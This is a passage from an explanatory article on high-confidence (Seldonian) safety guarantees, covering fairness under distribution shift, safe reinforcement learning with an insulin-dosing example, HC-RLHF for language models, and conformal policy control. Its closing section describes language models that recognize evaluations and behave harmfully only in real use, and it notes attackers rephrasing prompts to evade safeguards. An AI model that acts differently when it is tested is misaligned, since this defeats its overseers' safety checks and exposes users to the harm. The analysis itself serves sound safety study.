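On the student data, though, Shifty tended to return NSF under three of the five definitions, which the paper's introduction says "rarely happens in practice". The rival methods returned models in those three cases, but the models were unfair too often. Giguere and colleagues argue that the constraints were simply very strict.

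Two independent teams reran the experiments. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, used the original code, which took 80 hours to run. They confirmed that Shifty's models stayed fair, but could not confirm that Shifty achieved this without losing accuracy. Shifty and the algorithms it was compared with used different kinds of classifier and different training methods, so a difference in accuracy might not be due to the fairness guarantee. Buchner and colleagues also found settings in the code that didn't match the paper.

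Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a diabetes dataset and a small neural network. According to the notes to their code, also titled *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Shifty never returned an unfair model and lost about 3 per cent in accuracy compared with other fairness methods. The team found too little evidence that more training data helps Shifty avoid NSF. The fairness result held up in both reruns, but it is the easiest one to achieve because every NSF counts as fair. The doubts are about how often Shifty returns a model and how good that model is.

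### Changes that no single group explains

Some shifts have nothing to do with group sizes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a dermatology model whose performance differed by at most about 1 per cent between age groups where its developers tested it, and by about 16 to 21 per cent elsewhere. In the new settings it still worked well for younger patients but did worse the older the patient was. A change in the proportion of old and young patients could not have caused this, because it would not affect performance within each age group, so reweighting by age would not have caught the problem.

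For cases like this, Giguere offers a second method, which limits the total size of the shift without saying what kind of shift it is. It measures size by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z) / P(z)),

where P(z) is the probability of a case of type z in the training data and Q(z) is its probability after release. The divergence is zero if nothing changes, and it grows as types of case that used to be rare become common. The user supplies a limit ε. Giguere then adapts a known result, which says that the average harm after release is at most

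old average + the smallest value, over all c > 0, of (ε + Λ(c)) / c.

Here Λ(c) is the logarithm of the average of e^(c(h − old average)) over the old distribution, where h is the harm in a single case. It measures how widely harm varies from case to case. If harm were the same in every case, Λ would be zero, and a large enough c would make the extra term arbitrarily small. Nobody knows the old distribution exactly either, so the algorithm takes the worst result over a set of distributions that very probably contains it.

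The limit ε is much harder to choose than a tolerance because, as with the penalty weight λ, the user can't easily foresee its effect. Giguere set ε to 0.182 in his experiments. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, a shift of that size can raise the rate from 4 per cent to about 20 per cent. To guarantee a rate below 5 per cent after such a shift, the original rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent, or one case in 2,000.

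Giguere tested the method on the student records under three definitions of fairness. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms again failed too often after the shift, while the new ones returned models that stayed fair. The new algorithms again needed more data and produced less accurate models. This time, requiring fairness under the shift was rarely the reason, since in all but one experiment the best model that stayed fair under the shift was almost as accurate as the best model that was fair only on the training data. The algorithms couldn't find enough evidence to approve that model.

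The simulated shifts were also milder than ε = 0.182 allows. No student record could become more than 1.2 times as likely as before, so a 4 per cent harm rate could rise to 4.8 per cent at most. An algorithm that guards against a harm rate of 20 per cent is bound to reject many good models when the rate cannot exceed 4.8 per cent, and this probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

### What the user must still know about the future

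Each method replaces the assumption that nothing will change with an assumption about how much will change, and the training data can't confirm either. To use Shifty, users have to name the attribute whose proportions will change, give ranges that contain the new proportions, and be right that nothing else changes within each group. In the earlier example, if group B's harm rate rose from 12 to 20 per cent while the groups stayed the same size, the overall rate would be 5.6 per cent and the model would exceed its limit. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail if these assumptions are wrong.

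The KL method doesn't require the user to name an attribute, but it can't cover a type of case that had no chance of appearing in the training data. If such a case appears after release, the divergence is infinite, and no value of ε is large enough.

A user who only wants to limit an overall harm rate can avoid forecasting group sizes by applying the limit to each group separately. If the harm rate is under 5 per cent in both groups, it is under 5 per cent in any mix of them. This requires enough test cases from each group and assumes that the rates within the groups do not change.

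When a forecast is unavoidable, even a reasonable one can easily be wrong. In the census experiments, one sex made up 32.4 per cent of the training data. For the tests with an unknown shift, Giguere and colleagues allowed that share to range from 16.2 to 66.1 per cent, which seems generous. In their separate tests with a known shift, they set it at 15 per cent, just below that range.

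## Safe reinforcement learning and language models

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) from the rewards of earlier actions. A policy's actions affect which situations come next, whereas a grade predictor's output doesn't affect which students come next. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep policies from doing harm, and researchers use the term for at least three different aims.

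One aim is to limit the average harm a policy does, usually by formulating the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Each action earns a reward and may incur a safety cost, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply this to language models, treating each fragment of text the model writes as an action. A model can stay within budget on average and still give a few terrible answers, so they track how much of the budget remains as the model writes each answer and steer it away from continuations that would use up the rest. In theory, the ideal solution keeps answers within budget with a probability approaching one. Their working system, which searches among possible continuations,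 reached a safety rate of 91 per cent on one model and 100 per cent on another.

Safe exploration instead aims to avoid harm while the policy is still learning. A robot learning to walk by trial and error may fall down the stairs before it learns to avoid them.

Most Seldonian work tries to certify a new policy, before anyone uses it, from records collected under an old one. This work grew out of online advertising. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presented an algorithm that let the user choose a minimum level of performance and a failure probability δ. It trained a candidate policy on a fifth of the records, tested it on the rest, and returned No Solution Found (NSF) if the candidate failed the test. One case study used advertising data from a Fortune 20 company, where a bad policy would reduce clicks.

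This algorithm could rule out only one harm, poor performance. Four years later, in *Science*, Thomas and colleagues called the earlier work a stepping stone. They let the user define a harm separately from the reward and extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning.

### Testing a policy on another policy's records

You can test a grade predictor by running it on old records and counting the errors. *Advanced Topics*, another of the project's tutorials from UMass, explains why this doesn't work for a policy. If a patient had taken a different dose of insulin, their blood sugar would have been different, and the records don't show what it would have been.

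Seldonian algorithms get around this with importance sampling, the reweighting method that THEIA uses for delayed harms. For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each step:

w = ∏ π_new(action | situation) / π_old(action | situation).

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two possible actions, A and B. The old policy picks each action half the time, and the new one picks A 75 per cent of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5 for every A and 0.5 for every B. A record with 20 As therefore gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, although the old policy would produce such a record only about once in a million tries.

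The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on a few unusual records. In this example, about 0.6 per cent of the records carry 41 per cent of the expected weight. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 records from the old policy contain about as much information as 12 from the new one. If the task had 100 steps, it would take about five billion old records to provide as much information as one new record.

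Weights this large make Hoeffding's inequality impractical. If one record can count 3,300 times, the test needs about 11 million times as much data. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used a different bound, which caps each weighted result. Capping can only lower a policy's estimated performance, so the guarantee still holds, but it also undervalues a good policy's best results. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the test with this bound needed 900 records to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more careful method of choosing the candidate. The bootstrap, an approximate method, needed far fewer.

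In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) say that the algorithm from *Science* can't scale to large problems with several agents, because importance sampling is too inefficient. They work on cases such as a warehouse robot that must avoid hitting robots from other manufacturers. Their algorithm first uses part of the data to build a model of the environment and the other robots. It then uses the model to predict how the new policy would perform, and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors.

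The large weights matter less when the model is good, because there is little to correct. A bad model makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate stays right on average provided the old policy's probabilities are known. However, the method assumes that the robot's teammates won't change how they act when it gets a new policy, which is plausible for simple robots but much less so for people.

### The insulin experiment

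The best-known test of Seldonian reinforcement learning involved insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Before each meal, the simulated patient injected

(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are settings that have to be tuned to the individual. A doctor supplies a plausible range for each, and the algorithm tries to find a better part of that range without making low blood sugar more common or more severe.

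The experiment avoids the long product of ratios by making only one random choice a day, when it draws the patient's pair of settings from the doctor's range. The algorithm considers 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of that range. The basic weighting then amounts to averaging the results from the days whose settings fell inside the candidate's quarter. Sixty days of data would give each candidate about 15 relevant days.

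Because there are only 27 candidates, the algorithm tests them all on the same records instead of splitting the data. It divides δ = 0.05 among the tests and returns the passing candidate with the highest predicted performance. The tests are t-tests, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

In 200 trials with one simulated adult, the algorithm sometimes found a new policy with a month of data and always did with about five months. It never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of at most about 1.5 per cent, so this is good evidence that the rate was below 5 per cent. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data.

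By about 75 days, the unconstrained algorithm was also safe at least 95 per cent of the time, which was roughly when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning policies often. The safety test therefore added little delay, and it mattered most in the first two months. A real user wouldn't know when the risky period had ended, because only the simulator can show how often the unconstrained algorithm fails.

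The new policies increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which no constraint limited. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. This was correct, because none of the 27 candidates could improve the overall score without increasing that time.

The guarantee also doesn't cover data collection. The doctor's range included settings that often caused low blood sugar, and the patient had to use settings from the whole range to produce the records. The algorithm then guaranteed only that the new policy would be no worse than this mixture. Some variation is necessary, since a patient who always used the same settings would provide no evidence about others. Choosing how much variation to allow is a problem of safe exploration.

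Thomas and colleagues say their algorithm isn't meant for direct use on patients. The dose formula ignored insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulation left out exercise. They recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical use, and leave it to medical experts to decide what counts as harm.

### Systems that keep learning

The insulin algorithm learns from one batch of data and stops. A system that keeps learning has a new policy after every update, and each safety test applies only to the policy tested. If the system runs a new test at each update, the risks add up as they do for repeated runs. With daily updates at δ = 0.05, the combined limit on the probability of accepting at least one unsafe policy reaches 100 per cent on the twentieth day, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

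The same remedy, halving the share of δ with each update, requires less extra data than you might expect. The twentieth update's share is about 0.00000005, and a Hoeffding test at that level needs less than six times as many cases as a single test at 0.05.

Finding fresh test cases is harder. UMass warns that after a run returns "No Solution Found" (NSF), the next run needs entirely new data for its safety test. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed Daedalus, an algorithm that repeatedly collects data, looks for a better policy and switches to that policy if it passes the safety test. One version discards its test data after each switch. They recommended a version that keeps the data, although earlier test results then influence which policies it tries later, so its strict guarantee lasts only until the first switch. They expected the resulting error to be small, and in their experiments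 at most 0.6 per cent of the policies it approved were worse than promised.

The safety test assumes that the future will resemble the past, but people often want continual learning because the world is changing. Thomas and colleagues note that advertising companies commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. The guarantee therefore tends to be least reliable for the systems that most need frequent updates.

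The supplement to the *Science* paper suggests using confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them as data arrive. These would help with repeated testing but would not be enough by themselves to deal with a changing world. The project's tutorial still lists sequential problems and continual learning among its open questions.

### High-confidence safety for language models

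HC-RLHF, the language-model method from Chittepu and colleagues, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An earlier method called Safe RLHF used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. It maximized the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit, but it did not guarantee that the finished model would meet that limit.

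HC-RLHF adds one by making two changes. During training, it enforces a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

Here the cost is the harm score, and τ is the highest average the user will accept. K is several times larger than the final test requires, so that the model is likely to pass by a comfortable margin. Training automatically adjusts the penalty for breaking this constraint, so the user doesn't have to choose its weight.

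In the usual safety test after training, the model answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test bounds the average cost. The t-test makes the method quasi-Seldonian, though Hoeffding's inequality could replace it if the scores had a known range.

HC-RLHF doesn't need importance sampling, because it treats each answer as a single action and the new model can write new answers to the old prompts. An agent that spends hours sending emails and running code is harder to test, because other people's replies depend on what it does. Its developers would need a realistic simulation, a supervised trial, or enough old records to give a reliable estimate despite very large importance weights.

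Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all small by current standards. To check the guarantee, they ran 30 trials with the smallest model at δ = 0.1, which permits a failure rate of 10 per cent, and found no failures. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, just below the permitted level. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the training sets were resampled from the same data.

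Every candidate passed the safety test, and all of them were safe by the cost model's scoring, so the result would have been the same without the test. The experiment is therefore evidence that the pessimistic training works in this setting, but not that the test catches unsafe models.

Another experiment compared the two methods at five limits on the average cost, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 4,000 examples for the safety test.

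| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Each entry comes from a single trial, so the table can't establish a failure rate for either method. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this for Safe RLHF. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on the cost model, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

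### What an average harm score certifies

When a model passes, the guarantee covers its average score from the cost model on one distribution of prompts. Suppose 95 of 100 answers score −5 and the other five score +20. The average is −3.75, so the model can pass a test with τ = 0 even though one answer in twenty is very harmful. In Chittepu and colleagues' results, between 1 and 3 per cent of the HC-RLHF models' answers still scored above zero, which they treat as harmful.

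A user who cares about how often harmful answers occur could define g as the share of answers that score above zero, minus a tolerance. The framework already allows this, and it would be a better constraint for most purposes.

It would still depend on the cost model, which has a weakness that the HC-RLHF paper doesn't discuss. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between their scores matters in training. Adding 10 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF drops these terms. A score of zero therefore need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful, and a user can't tell what τ = 0 permits without checking the scores against answers that people have labelled.

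The language model is also trained to get low scores from this cost model. If the cost model wrongly gives low scores to, say, bad medical advice in a confident tone, training may produce more of it. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the same cost model scores those answers. Having people judge the answers in the safety test would help a lot, and a company releasing a model can afford a few thousand judgements.

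Finally, the guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to get around a model's safeguards. A prompt that makes up one in a million test cases barely affects the average, but an attacker who discovers it can send it as often as they like.

### Controlling a model that someone else trained

*Conformal Policy Control* takes a different approach, aimed at safe exploration. It starts with a policy already known to be acceptably safe and a new one that is more capable but untested. It then builds a mixture of the two by limiting how much more likely any action can become:

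π_β(action) ∝ min(π_new(action), β × π_safe(action)).

A small β keeps the mixture close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it approach the new policy. The method starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated risk, computed by importance sampling on earlier data, would exceed the user's limit α. Capping the ratio also keeps the importance weights from growing too large. If a 20-token answer is 1.5 times as likely at every token under the new policy, its overall ratio is again 3,300, and the cap reduces it. The drawback is that the system can't move far from the behaviour it has evidence about.

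In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design, where some sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals became infeasible. With moderate limits on the rate of infeasible proposals, it did slightly better at the task because it wasted fewer attempts. These limits still allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to be infeasible, which is acceptable if a failure only wastes a laboratory test, but not if it is a harmful medical answer.

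The guarantee limits the average risk over possible calibration datasets, with a small added term for how much one data point can change β. With α = 0.10, it would allow a procedure that produced a harmless policy on nine datasets in ten and a policy that always did harm on the tenth. A Seldonian algorithm with τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 may return a policy with a harm rate above 10 per cent on at most 5 per cent of datasets, though the guarantee doesn't limit how far above. The Seldonian guarantee is more informative for a decision that someone makes only once.

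Conformal control doesn't need access to the new model's training, so a user can apply it to a model that a third party trained. Seldonian candidate selection does require control of the training, but the safety test works on any fixed model. A hospital could use the test to accept or reject a model it had bought, provided the test cases hadn't been in the training data. The test couldn't make a rejected model safer, whereas conformal control can adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it.

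To compute the ratios in conformal control, the user must know the probabilities that the new model assigns to its answers, whereas a safety test needs only the answers. A company selling access to a model may not reveal those probabilities.

### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. AI developers have reported that some language models show signs of recognizing when they are being evaluated. A model that recognized a Seldonian safety test could undermine the test by behaving differently in use, though this connection is an inference.

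Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of real requests but to none that look like a test. It would pass any safety test made of recognizable test prompts, whatever the values of τ and δ, and adding more such prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

This is a case of distribution shift. A model can respond differently to a test only if something in its input reveals that it is a test, such as an artificial scenario or a fake email account. If the test inputs were drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the model could not tell them apart, and the guarantee would hold even for a model that was trying to deceive its testers. For a chatbot, developers could come close to this by testing on a random sample of recent real conversations. This is much harder for an agent, because a test that is safe to run usually has to replace real bank accounts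 and people with imitations, which the model may detect.
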